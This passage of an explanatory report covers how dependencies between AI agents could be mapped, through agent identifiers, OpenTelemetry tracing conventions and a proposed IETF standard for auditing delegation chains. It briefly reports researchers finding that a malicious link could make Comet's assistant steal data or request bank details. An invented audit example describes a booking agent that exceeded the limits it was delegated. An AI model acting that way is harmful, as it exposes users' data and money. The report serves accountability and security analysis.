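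Amazon has commercial reasons to discriminate against rival agents. It earns money from advertising, and The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's remark that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see ads. Amazon also has its own shopping assistants. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) describes two, Rufus, which recommends products, and Buy For Me, which shops across other brands. If every rival agent had to identify itself to Amazon, Amazon would decide which competitors could serve its customers.

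Not identifying an agent only partly protects it from being blocked. On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, which by Amazon's account does not identify itself while browsing. Constantin reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, and that users saw a notice about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon had also detected Comet without an identifier. Identifiers make blocking easier and more precise, but large sites with skilled staff can manage without them. Small sites probably can't, so they may have better reason to want signatures.

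Sites have legitimate reasons to want to know which agents are visiting them. Kaba cited security researchers who reported that one click on a malicious link could make Comet's assistant steal data, and that Comet would visit an obvious phishing site and ask the user for bank details. A site that could tell which agents had such a flaw could block them until their operators fixed it. This argument is sound in principle, but Amazon's evidence for it was weak. Smith noted that only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

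An agent can also strain a site's servers by opening pages much faster than a person would. A site that can't tell agents apart may have to slow them all down because of one. Signatures would let it set a separate limit for each operator. But Kaba doesn't claim in his letter that Comet overloaded Amazon. The costs he described came from detecting the agent and developing ways to block it, and Amazon would have avoided most of them if the agent had identified itself.

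A site may need to know which product is visiting to protect its security, and it needs at least some way to count each visitor's requests to manage load. Neither purpose requires the power to exclude an agent because it competes with the site's own. But the same identifier can be used for all three, and Web Bot Auth leaves each site to decide its own policy.

This limits what identifiers can reveal about dependencies. An agent whose users shop mainly on Amazon depends heavily on Amazon, and signing its requests makes it easier for Amazon to block. Operators therefore have reason to hide their agents from sites that they expect to block them, so records based on signed requests would tend to omit the dependencies that are most likely to fail. Comet's link to Amazon is well documented only because the companies went to court over it.

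### Proof of good standing without a name

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), a report on an IETF meeting, the digital identity specialist Heather Flanagan argues that a service can establish what an agent may do without always learning who authorized it. She is mainly worried that services could use identifiers to connect one person's activities across many sites. The same idea might help prevent sites from discriminating against particular agents, if a site could learn that an agent is in good standing without learning which agent it is.

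Meunier and Major put anonymous authentication outside Web Bot Auth's scope and say that agents meant to remain unidentified should not use it. The closest it comes is pseudonymity. An agent can sign with a key that the site knows but can't connect to any address, and the site can then tell when the same key holder returns.

Privacy Pass, a standard that the IETF published in 2024, lets a trusted issuer hand out tokens that, somewhat like cash, don't identify their holder. For agents, an issuer could inspect a deployer's security and then sign a batch of disguised tokens. The deployer would remove the disguise and use one token at each site. The site could verify the issuer's signature, but even the issuer could not match the token to the deployer.

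This would deal with load fairly well, because the issuer could ration tokens and each would work only once. It would do less for security, because a site that noticed a dangerous agent could not identify it to the issuer, and the agent could keep visiting until its tokens ran out. Agents might not stay anonymous either. Amazon recognised Comet and Muse without any identifier, presumably from how they behaved or how their software was built, and a token would not hide those signs. The issuer would also control who got tokens, and a strict or self-interested one could exclude small deployers much as Amazon might.

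Amazon would probably reject such a token, since it wants to decide which agents take part. A smaller shop that worried only about overload might accept one, but its log would then show only that approved agents had visited. The issuer could publish how many tokens each deployer received, which would give a rough idea of the deployer's activity. Even so, nobody could use the tokens to work out which agents depended on the shop.

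## OpenTelemetry's conventions for tracing AI agents

An airline can learn from a signed request whose agent is visiting, but not what the agent did beforehand, because the model calls and the flight search took place between the deployer and other suppliers. The deployer can record those steps. Software companies already keep such records, mostly to find out why a program is slow or failing.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises tracing. OpenTelemetry (2026) describes instrumentation, which is code that observes an application and records what happens; a protocol, which carries the records between programs; and semantic conventions, which are agreed names for the records' contents. The conventions let people working independently on different software produce compatible records. Since 2024 the project has been writing conventions for AI models and agents.

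### How a trace holds together

A span records one timed operation. It has its own ID and the ID of its trace, and every span except the first also has the ID of its parent, the span that caused it. A program can use these parent links to rebuild the whole request as a tree, even if the spans arrive out of order from different machines.

When one program calls another over the network, it has to pass the IDs along. It usually does this in a header called `traceparent`, which the W3C Trace Context standard defines. An example is `00-a3f1c2d4e5b60718293a4b5c6d7e8f90-1b2c3d4e5f607182-01`.

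| Part of the line | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `00` | Version of the format |
| The next 32 characters | Trace ID, the same on every call in the trace |
| The next 16 characters | ID of the span that made this call |
| `01` | A flag showing that the caller is keeping this trace |

The program that receives the call starts its own span, copies the caller's trace ID and records the caller's span as its parent. If it ignores the IDs sent with the call, its spans form a trace separate from the caller's. The IDs are numbers that don't identify a user or company.

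Each program sends its spans to a collector, which forwards them to a database. Honeycomb, which sells such a database, published a guide called *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026), in which the collector converts different AI record formats into one and removes sensitive content before exporting the data. Eom, Groves and colleagues note in *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* that this can happen before any data leaves the network of the company running the programs.

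### A vocabulary for agents

An ordinary web trace might show that a program contacted a certain address and waited two seconds. The generative AI conventions add what kind of operation it was. These are the main ones for agents:

| Operation | What the span records |
| --- | --- |
| `chat` | A call to a model |
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service |
| `invoke_agent` | Giving an agent a task |
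| `invoke_workflow` | Running steps that the developer fixed in advance |
| `execute_tool` | Running a tool |
| `retrieval` | Fetching documents for a model to use |

A span also has a kind. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an `invoke_agent` span is normally of kind CLIENT if the agent runs on a remote service, and can be INTERNAL if it runs inside the same program as its caller. The kind helps map dependencies between agents because a remote agent may belong to another company, while an internal one is part of the deployer's own software.

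The details of an operation go into attributes. Only some of them matter for dependencies, and deployers can leave several of those out.

| Attribute | When to record it | What it adds to a map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Always | The model's supplier, as far as the instrumentation can tell |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | If available | The model that the agent asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended | The model that answered |
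| `gen_ai.agent.name` | If available | Which agent was working |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | In the name of each `execute_tool` span | Which tool it used |
| `server.address` | Recommended for remote calls | Where the call went |
| `error.type` | If the operation failed | What went wrong |

The model an application requests can differ from the one that responds. For example, an application might request `gpt-4` and get a response from a specific version, `gpt-4-0613`. Someone counting the agents that share one model's flaw needs to know the version. HubSpot's customers can't see which OpenAI model Breeze uses for a given task, but HubSpot could record it in the attribute for the responding model.

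Developers choose the names of their agents and tools, so two companies may each have an agent called `Math Tutor`, and the flight-search tool may appear as `Flights` in one deployer's traces and `search_flights` in another's. The server address is more useful for joining records across companies, because a public web address means the same thing in everyone's traces. But it is only a recommended attribute, and OpenTelemetry's own examples include `10.1.2.80` and `/tmp/my.sock`, which are meaningful only within the network or machine they come from.

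### Tools behind the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. A client in the agent's software calls an MCP server, which gives it access to the tool. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), when MCP spread rapidly in 2025, the agent and the MCP server produced separate traces with nothing to connect them.

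OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions define one span for the client's end of a call and another for the server's. If the client passes on the trace ID and the server uses it, the server's span becomes a child of the client's. If the agent's software has already recorded the call as an `execute_tool` span, the MCP instrumentation adds its details to that span instead of creating a second one. With a second span, the same call might be counted twice in a graph.

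The client's span also records how the client and server communicated. The value `pipe` means that the server ran on the same machine as the agent, while a network call has a value such as `tcp`. A tool reached through `pipe` may still depend on outside suppliers. For example, a small MCP server on the deployer's machine may only forward each request to a flight-search company.

### One trace of the Lisbon trip

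In this invented example, the deployer's agent is called `trip-planner`. It sends its model calls through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to model providers. It finds flights with an MCP tool and gives the fare conditions to a sub-agent, `fare-checker`. The sub-agent runs in the same program but uses a model from the French provider Mistral. The trace covers the planning up to the choice of a flight.

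| No. | Span | Parent | Kind | Recorded provider | Server address | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `invoke_agent trip-planner` | None | INTERNAL | `openai` | None | 0.0–9.0 |
| 2 | `chat model-a` | 1 | CLIENT | `openai` | `gateway.example` | 0.1–1.6 |
| 3 | `tools/call search_flights` | 1 | CLIENT | None | `flights.example` | 1.7–3.9 |
| 4 | `invoke_agent fare-checker` | 1 | INTERNAL | `mistral_ai` | None | 4.0–7.2 |
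| 5 | `chat model-b` | 4 | CLIENT | `mistral_ai` | `api.mistral.ai` | 4.1–7.1 |
| 6 | `chat model-a` | 1 | CLIENT | `openai` | `gateway.example` | 7.3–8.9 |

A short program could turn these spans into a dependency graph:

1. Make a node for each agent that has an `invoke_agent` span.
2. For each CLIENT span, follow the parent links upwards to the nearest agent. That agent made the call.
3. Draw an arrow from the agent to the server address.
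4. If one agent's span lies beneath another's, draw an arrow from the upper agent to the lower one.
5. Merge identical arrows and keep a count.

This gives four arrows. `trip-planner` calls the gateway twice, the flight-search company once and `fare-checker` once, and `fare-checker` calls Mistral once. The parent links connect Mistral to the sub-agent, which shows that the deployer could end its dependence on Mistral by replacing `fare-checker`. A plain list of the same calls might suggest that `trip-planner` used Mistral for everything.

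Suppose the gateway forwards its requests to P, the model provider from the earlier example, and the flight-search tool also runs on P. The true graph has six arrows, but the trace shows neither P nor the two arrows that lead to it. If P failed, the agent would lose both its planning model and its flight search.

The trace also gives the wrong provider in spans 1, 2 and 6, which name OpenAI even though it has no part in this trip. Many hosting services and gateways accept requests in OpenAI's format, so developers often reach them with OpenAI's client software, and the instrumentation then records `openai`. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider "may differ from the actual model provider". Anyone who used this attribute to plan for outages would count the Lisbon agent as affected by an outage at OpenAI but not by one at P.

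### Seeing past a gateway

OpenTelemetry partly anticipated that a gateway can hide which server answers a request. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* calls for recording the address of the server behind any intermediary, if it is available. The deployer's software often can't get that address, since the gateway chooses where to send the request. The name of the model that answered may suggest who hosts it, but several companies can host the same model.

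The gateway's operator does know, and can pass this information on. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* explains how the company's AI gateway sends the customer a span for each request, including the model and the provider. If the customer gives the gateway a trace ID and a parent span ID, the gateway's span appears in the customer's own trace. If the gateway on the Lisbon trip worked like this, the deployer would see the arrow from the gateway to P.

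Finding the provider might still take extra work. Cloudflare records it as `gen_ai.model.provider`, whereas the conventions call it `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a program that looked only for the standard name would miss it.

The search tool's link to P is harder to see. A gateway's customers pay it to handle model calls and want to know where those calls went, but the search company has little reason to disclose its supplier. If the search company accepts the deployer's `traceparent` line, its trace will show the call to P under the same trace ID as the Lisbon trip, and an investigator with both companies' records could match them exactly. But the search company's spans go to its own collector, which the deployer can't read. A separate proposed standard covers records that cross company boundaries.

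The Lisbon trace also doesn't show fallbacks, because nothing failed. In other traces, a `chat` span with the error `timeout`, followed by a successful `chat` span at another provider's address, can show that a fallback worked on that occasion. A deployer could get this evidence without waiting for an outage by blocking its main provider during a test and looking at the traces. It would learn much more about its exposure from this test than from a year of normal operation.

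### Getting software to produce spans

A trace includes only the operations that instrumentation has recorded. Developers build agents with many frameworks, and each needs its own instrumentation. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), writing instrumentation requires finding suitable places to attach to the framework, matching its operations to the conventions, testing the result and keeping it working as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

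A deployer can also observe its agents without changing their source code. In October 2026 OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of a tool that does this for running Linux applications by capturing their traces and service dependencies. It relies mainly on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small monitoring programs run inside the operating system. The tool could reveal a supplier that the deployer's developers had forgotten to instrument.

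Gateways can also trace agents' activity. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* advertises a gateway that logs every model call and MCP tool call passing through it, even from old scripts that nobody has instrumented. TrueFoundry sells a competing gateway, but Wang (2026), writing for the company in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, acknowledges that a gateway can't record an agent's planning, tools that run locally or any call that bypasses it.

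By combining some of these methods, a careful deployer could probably list nearly all of its direct suppliers, but none of the methods would identify those suppliers' own suppliers.

### What sampling removes

Storing every trace can be expensive. Snowflake says that agent traces run longer than those of ordinary applications and contain more and larger spans, and that teams often drop some of their data to save money. Snowflake sells storage for traces, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem, but its reasoning is plausible because an agent may call a model dozens of times for one request.

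The usual way to save money is sampling, or keeping only a fraction of traces. In the simplest form, the program that starts a trace decides at random whether to keep it and passes the decision on in the last part of the `traceparent` line. The other programs follow that decision, so the trace is either complete or absent.

Sampling does little harm to estimates of common events, but it can remove rare links from the map. Suppose a deployer keeps 1% of its traces, and its agent uses a currency-conversion service in 100 out of 100,000 traces. Each of those 100 traces has a 99% chance of being lost, so the deployer has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of losing them all and missing the link.

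| How often the agent uses the link | Uses in 100,000 traces | Chance of seeing it with 1% kept | Chance of seeing it with 10% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 100 traces | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 1,000 traces | 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 10,000 traces | 10 | 10% | 65% |

The deployer would need about 300,000 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing the currency service at the 1% rate. Even then, it would know little about how often the agent uses the service. Suppose the agent uses it 100 times over 100,000 traces, and the deployer estimates that number by multiplying its sightings by 100. The estimate would be zero about 37% of the time and at least 200 about 26% of the time.

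A rarely used link can be important. A backup provider may handle no traffic for months and then all of it for an hour. The rarely used currency service might be the only one that can price a ticket in a certain currency.

OpenTelemetry lists some attributes that instrumentation should set when a span starts because they can matter for sampling, including the provider, the requested model and the server address. In principle, a deployer could use them to keep every call to an unusual address. That doesn't work well if the decision to keep or drop the whole trace is made when its first span starts, because the services `trip-planner` will call aren't known yet.

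A better method for this purpose is for the collector to wait until each trace is finished, then keep every trace that includes an error or a rarely seen address, along with a random sample of the rest. This would preserve the traces in which a fallback took over. However, the collector has to hold all the spans until then, and the sample is no longer representative, so anyone using it to estimate ordinary traffic would have to correct for the extra traces.

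A deployer can also keep counts separately from traces. The conventions define a measurement, `gen_ai.client.operation.duration`, that records how long model operations take, broken down by provider and model. A program can record every call in it, including those whose traces the deployer discards, so a provider that handled only ten calls would still appear. The count wouldn't show which agent made the calls or why, unless the deployer added that information.

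### Prompts and answers are optional

A span for a model call can include the whole conversation, but the conventions leave it out by default. Prompts, answers and system instructions are all "opt-in" attributes, and OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and answers are likely to contain personal data. The list of tools available to an agent is also opt-in, partly because it can be very long.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how tracing works in VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant. Once the user turns on tracing, Copilot exports model names, token counts (a measure of the amount of text) and durations. A separate setting adds prompts, answers, and what the agent sent to its tools and received from them.

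A company that wants to record the content can put it on the spans, where anyone with access to the traces can read it. It can also store the text elsewhere, with stricter access and earlier deletion, and put only a reference on the span. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic. Not all products leave content out by default. Cloudflare lists prompts and answers among the data its gateway exports.

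The Lisbon graph was built from parent links, operation names, agent names and server addresses, without any of this text. The times and errors would help to estimate exposure. A deployer could therefore delete what people said to its agents and keep the records that show dependencies.

There are two exceptions. The first is a general-purpose tool, with a name like `fetch_page`, that can visit any website. The site's address is in the text the agent sends to the tool, so without that text the map shows only `fetch_page`, unless the deployer also traces the tool's web requests. The second is the optional list of tools, which would show which tools an agent could have used, and hence some possible substitutes, while the spans show only the ones it did use.

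A trace without text can still harm privacy. Cloudflare's customers can attach user IDs and team names to their spans, and a tool name such as `book_clinic` reveals something about a person if it appears next to their ID. Before sharing a map of dependencies, a deployer could remove these IDs and merge the individual spans into arrows and counts.

### Where the traces go

Traces that follow OpenTelemetry's public standard are private. Whoever configures the software chooses the address of the collector that receives them, and no copy goes to the OpenTelemetry project, a regulator or any other public body. Copilot's default address is on the user's machine. Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* shows how to send traces from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a customer's Snowflake account by editing a settings file.

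Customers using coding agents like these can therefore have their own detailed traces. The Lisbon traveller can't, because that traveller's agent runs on the deployer's machines and sends its spans to the deployer's collector.

Companies that store traces for others, such as Honeycomb, Datadog and Snowflake, hold records from many deployers. In principle, such a company could count how many of its customers depended on P. Its contracts might well forbid that, and customers would have reason to object. Snowflake promotes its gateway partly by promising that only people the customer approves can read full prompts and answers.

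A regulator that wanted a map of dependencies between agents would have to ask each company for its part. Each deployer could submit a list of its connections, with server addresses and counts, rather than the traces themselves. The list would perhaps fill a page. If tool providers did the same, the regulator could link the lists by matching server addresses. Shared conventions would make the lists easier to produce and combine, but they don't give anyone the right to ask for them.

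### Versions and status

OpenTelemetry set up a working group for generative AI in April 2024. At first it dealt only with calls to models, and wanted different instrumentation to record such things as the model's name and the number of tokens in the same way. Agents and tools came later. Greptime lists the changes release by release:

| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
| --- | --- |
| v1.37 | `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`; combined records of a conversation replaced separate events for each message |
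| v1.38 | Scores for the quality of answers; tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| v1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| v1.40 | Spans for retrieving documents; counts of tokens that a provider had stored for reuse |
| v1.41 | `invoke_workflow`; the tool's name in every `execute_tool` span name; separate definitions for remote and local agents |

The project then moved this work to its own repository so that it could change on a separate schedule from the rest of OpenTelemetry. The project created the repository on 5 May 2026, and it had 123 open issues by 22 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Version 1.42 of the main conventions marked the old definitions as moved.

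Wang checked the new repository on 21 August 2026 and found that it had no official release and still marked the conventions as "Development", OpenTelemetry's label for unfinished work. An undated review by the consultancy Rubinlake, *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, reports the same label on every generative AI convention. Two other accounts are therefore wrong, at least as of the summer. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, wrote on 22 June that the working group had stabilised the conventions that month, and OpenObserve describes the main attributes for model calls as stable or nearly so.

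Shah's article also relies on `gen_ai.system`, which OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists as deprecated. He may have mistaken the conventions' move to a new repository for a stable release. Fngi (2026) still described the conventions as unstable in October, in *Day 29｜展望*, part of a practitioner's series on monitoring agents.

Despite the label, Greptime thinks that the conventions' core ideas have settled and that building on them is a reasonable bet, though names and structures may still change. A changed name is a nuisance for a single deployer and a bigger problem for anyone combining records from many companies, because old and new names are in use at the same time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells the makers of existing instrumentation not to switch to the new format by default, so that updates don't break their users' systems. A company has to choose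 the new format in its settings.

The current convention records the supplier xAI as `x_ai` in the attribute `gen_ai.provider.name`, while the old one records it as `xai` in `gen_ai.system`. A program that counted the agents using xAI would have to look for both, as well as for variants like Cloudflare's. Fngi warns that when an update changes a name, a dashboard that filters on the old one may lose data without showing any error. On a dependency map that relied on the old name, the agent's arrow to xAI would disappear, just as it would if the agent had stopped using xAI.

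## The proposed internet standard for auditing chains of agents

An OpenTelemetry trace usually stays with the company that produced it and records what ran but not who allowed it. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT propose a way to fill both gaps. Everyone involved in a job would write their own records, and an auditor could later use a shared identifier to combine them, even if they came from several companies.

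### Where the proposal stands

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and no IETF group has adopted this one. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the field names in their examples placeholders. The current version, dated 7 September 2026, expires on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it.

The first version, IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), dates from May. That month Kühlewind also requested a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether a topic deserves its own working group. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, expected about 100 people to attend and listed six existing groups whose technology overlapped with the proposal. Birkholz (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, quoted another participant, Thomas Fossati, who thought the overlap was "both good and bad". The IETF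 declined the request on 6 July without publishing a reason, so it is unclear whether the overlap contributed to the decision.

Flanagan confirms that a session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter, and ten minutes for questions to attendees. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether a working group will follow. The reaction in the room would not have settled this. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describes a similar session in July, where a show of hands was non-binding and participants were to confirm any consensus on a mailing list.

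### What each party writes down

In the proposed design, a job that passes from a user to an agent and on to other companies would leave records in this way:

1. The user's software records what the user asked for, under a trace ID that all the job's records will share.
2. The agent sends an "audit context" with each call. It contains the trace ID, the ID of the event that led to the call, and the delegation chain so far.
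3. The service that receives the call records the request as it arrived, under the same trace ID.
4. If the service has an agent of its own that passes the job on, that agent adds itself to the chain. Nobody may remove or reorder the earlier names.
5. If someone later disputes the result, an auditor collects the records and follows the links between them.

The audit context could travel in a request header or inside the access token that lets the agent use the service. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest starting from the W3C trace context that OpenTelemetry uses, but it would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permission.

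There are four types of record. The examples below are simplified from the draft:

| Type | What it captures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals | A user asks for a cheap flight |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | An agent creates an event in a user's calendar |
| Delegation | One party giving another some authority, with limits | The agent allows a sub-agent to send email until 10:30 |
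| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | The user lets the agent write to a calendar that it could previously only read |

A delegation record shows what an agent was allowed to do and until when, which a span does not. In the Lisbon trace, a span showed that `trip-planner` started `fare-checker`, but not whether `fare-checker` was allowed to buy a ticket.

The draft is less clear about who writes the action records. In its overview, the agent writes them and services write a separate "service record", which is not one of the four types. Elsewhere, Kühlewind and Birkholz want the record to reflect the request as the service saw it, whatever the agent reported. An auditor would ideally have both accounts, because any discrepancy would be informative.

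The records go to an audit store, which could be an ordinary database. Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer that someone other than the agent's operator run the store, since an agent's own records are weak evidence in a dispute. They also allow a simpler arrangement in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. A deployer would then get some records from its suppliers without a central body, but the auditor would have to trust the companies whose conduct was in question.

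### Attestation and transparency

An auditor needs to check whether a record is authentic and whether it existed at the time claimed. Kühlewind and Birkholz use attestation for the first check and a transparency log for the second.

The simplest form of attestation is a digital signature by the agent or service that wrote the record. A stronger form adds evidence, which another party checks, about which software was running and how it was configured. A transparency log is an append-only list that issues a receipt for each record registered in it. Once a company has registered a record, it can't credibly deny that the record existed or claim that the contents were different.

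Checking both signatures and receipts would expose two kinds of fraud that either check alone could miss. If a booking agency rewrote its record of an order after a complaint, it could sign the new version with its own key, but that version would not match the receipt for the original. If a stranger wrote a record in the agency's name, a receipt would prove when the forged record entered the log, but the stranger could not produce the agency's signature.

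A record that was false when the agency signed and registered it could pass both checks. Evidence about the software makes it harder for a false record to pass, but software that works correctly can still record a false input. Neither method can recover a record that nobody wrote.

Companies have begun to sell parts of this design. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a gateway that puts fingerprints of its logs into a transparency log, while the logs stay in customer-controlled storage. Outside "witnesses" can check that nobody has rewritten or shortened the history. Traefik keeps these records separate from its customers' ordinary traces so that sampling does not affect them. A deployer that keeps only 1% of its traces will probably have lost the one in dispute. These are the vendor's own claims, and the gateway can record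 only the traffic that passes through it.

### Three agents and the wrong ticket

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. She ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel, and she doesn't know which of the three agents to blame.

They don't work through the records, so the details here are invented. All four records have the same trace ID.

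| Record | Written by | Follows from | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, interaction | The user's app | None | The user wants an economy ticket that she can cancel, for at most €300 |
| R2, delegation | The user's agent | R1 | The agency's agent may buy one economy ticket that she can cancel, for at most €300 |
| R3, delegation | The agency's agent | R2 | The airline's agent may issue one ticket in any class, for at most €1,500 |
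| R4, action | The airline's agent | R3 | It issued a business-class ticket for €1,140, with no right to cancel |

The auditor compares each record with the one it follows from. R2 repeats the user's limits. R3 drops the class and the right to cancel, and raises the price limit to five times what R2 allowed. R4 is within the limits of R3. The agency's agent made the mistake, and the user can ask the agency for a refund.

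If the limits had already been missing from R2, the user's own agent would be at fault. If R3 had included them and the airline had sold the ticket anyway, the airline would be at fault. The agency could have found the mistake in its own records, since it received R2 and wrote R3, but it might have little reason to admit it. Neither of the other two companies could have found the mistake alone, because the log of the user's agent contains a correct instruction and the airline's log contains an order that it fulfilled as asked.

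The auditor also has to look for an authorization transition record, because the user may have approved a more expensive ticket when the cheap ones sold out, which would mean the agency had permission. But an approval may be weak evidence of what the user wanted. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on advice from the US standards institute NIST, people who are constantly asked for approval may start to give it by reflex, which weakens accountability.

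The example is easy partly because R1 contains numbers. In the draft, the user asks only for "a cheap flight". If her agent had turned that into a limit of €1,500, the records would show where the number first appeared, but someone would still have to judge whether €1,500 was a reasonable reading of "cheap".

Missing records make an audit harder, but not always impossible. If the agency had never written R3, R4 would still refer to it, so the auditor would know that a record was missing. The airline might also have kept the order's access token, which in this design specifies what the airline's agent was allowed to do. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that they have no solution if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude.

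### What the records add to a dependency map

The delegation chain on the airline's record would run from the user through her agent and the agency's agent. A reader could trace the delegation from the user's agent to the agency and from the agency to the airline. This improves on a signature or an agent card, which shows only direct links.

It is less clear whether the records would reveal model provider P behind the flight-search tool. The search company calls P as an ordinary customer and does not pass on the traveller's authority, so there might be nothing to put in a delegation record. An action record could capture the call, but only if the search company treated it as part of the traveller's job.

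Whether it would have to do so depends on whether the search company counts as an agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz expect services to record the requests they receive, and agents to also report the tools and sub-agents they call. They define an agent as software whose behaviour depends at least partly on a non-deterministic process, typically a language model. A search tool that uses a model to interpret queries could fit that definition, but the company might reasonably describe it as an ordinary service.

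The login method could also break the chain. The draft builds on OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. On the mailing list, the engineer Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on chains where some steps use cookies or API keys, which are long passwords that identify a customer. Companies commonly use API keys to call model providers, so this gap could affect the link to P in particular.

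Attestation might sometimes help, because evidence about an agent's configuration could include the model it was set up to use. If that model ran on another company's servers, that company would need to attest to it separately.

Auditors would also need access to the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest an optional way for auditors to search a store of records by session, user, agent, tool or period. An auditor could then find out which agents used the search tool in the week before it failed, which a monitor without stored logs can't do. But the results would cover only the stores the auditor could search. The draft charter leaves auditing policies to others, so it doesn't settle who may act as an auditor or whether companies must give auditors access.

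### What a shared identifier gives away

Suppose a user asks her agent to arrange a day in Lisbon with a flight, a medical appointment and a job interview. The airline, the clinic and the employer all receive the same trace ID. If the airline and the clinic compared their records, they could tell that the passenger was also the patient.

Each new job would get a new trace ID, which limits how long that ID could be used to track a user. But the delegation chain in the draft's examples also contains a user ID, `user-123`. If that ID stayed the same across jobs, services that pooled their records could track the user for years.

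Agents' records may also reveal more than a browsing history would. Flanagan points out that visits to several airline websites reveal little about a person, but her instructions to an agent to find a flight could reveal that she has a medical condition and is keeping an interview from her employer.

A company also reveals information about itself when it sends the audit context to a supplier. Kühlewind and Birkholz explain that the supplier can tell from the trace ID that a larger workflow exists and roughly how big it is. The delegation chain identifies everyone who took part earlier, at least by pseudonym, and the links between events show how the company has arranged the work. The airline could learn which agents the booking agency uses and in what order. People already use ordinary tracing data to profile customers and to scout systems before attacking them.

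The draft suggests several technical replies, each of which affects a dependency map differently:

| Reply | What it hides | Cost to the map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register a hash in place of the content | Prompts, answers and tool outputs | Small, because the map mainly needs names and times |
| Encrypt the chain identifier to a chosen auditor | The link between different services' records | None for that auditor, but nobody else can join the records |
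| Use a different identifier with each service | The same link | Matching individual requests requires a table that connects the identifiers |
| Replace the delegation chain with an opaque identifier at a company's boundary | Who took part earlier | The path ends at the boundary unless the company opens its own records |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Nobody can turn it back into the text, but anyone who is given the text can check that it matches. If the text is short and predictable, such as a fare, an outsider could guess it and check the guess against the hash, unless the company mixes in random characters first. Recording only hashes hinders someone investigating what agents did more than someone mapping the dependencies between them. If the user's app had registered only a hash of R1, the auditor would need the app's copy to find out what the user had asked for.

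Even a hash does not hide everything, since registering one reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

Separate identifiers for each service are more of a problem. Suppose the flight-search tool also handles hotels, and sends flight queries to P and hotel queries to another provider. Two agents use the tool equally often, one only for flights and the other only for hotels. Joined records would show that the flight agent depends on P for every search and that the hotel agent doesn't depend on P at all. If nobody could match the requests, the records would show only that half the tool's traffic goes to P, and each agent would appear to depend on P for half its searches.

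| | Flight agent | Hotel agent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of searches that need P, from joined records | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same share, estimated from the tool's totals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total is the same either way, so lists of companies and counts would be enough for a regulator that wanted to know how much work relied on P. But they would badly mislead the flight agent's deployer about its own exposure. The deployer could ask the search company how it routes flight queries, which might be simpler than joining millions of records, but the company would have to be willing to answer.

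Opaque identifiers remove information that the airline might have used to trace the chain beyond the booking agency. The agency would keep the table that translates them, so an auditor could still reconstruct the chain with the agency's help. A map across many companies would require every company that used such identifiers to share its table or supply a summary.

### Which purposes need an identity

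Flanagan writes that a service might want to identify an agent to establish who is liable for a mistake, give the agent better service, keep out malicious requests, or protect its business. She argues that these purposes require different information, and that some may not require identifying the agent. Knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it.

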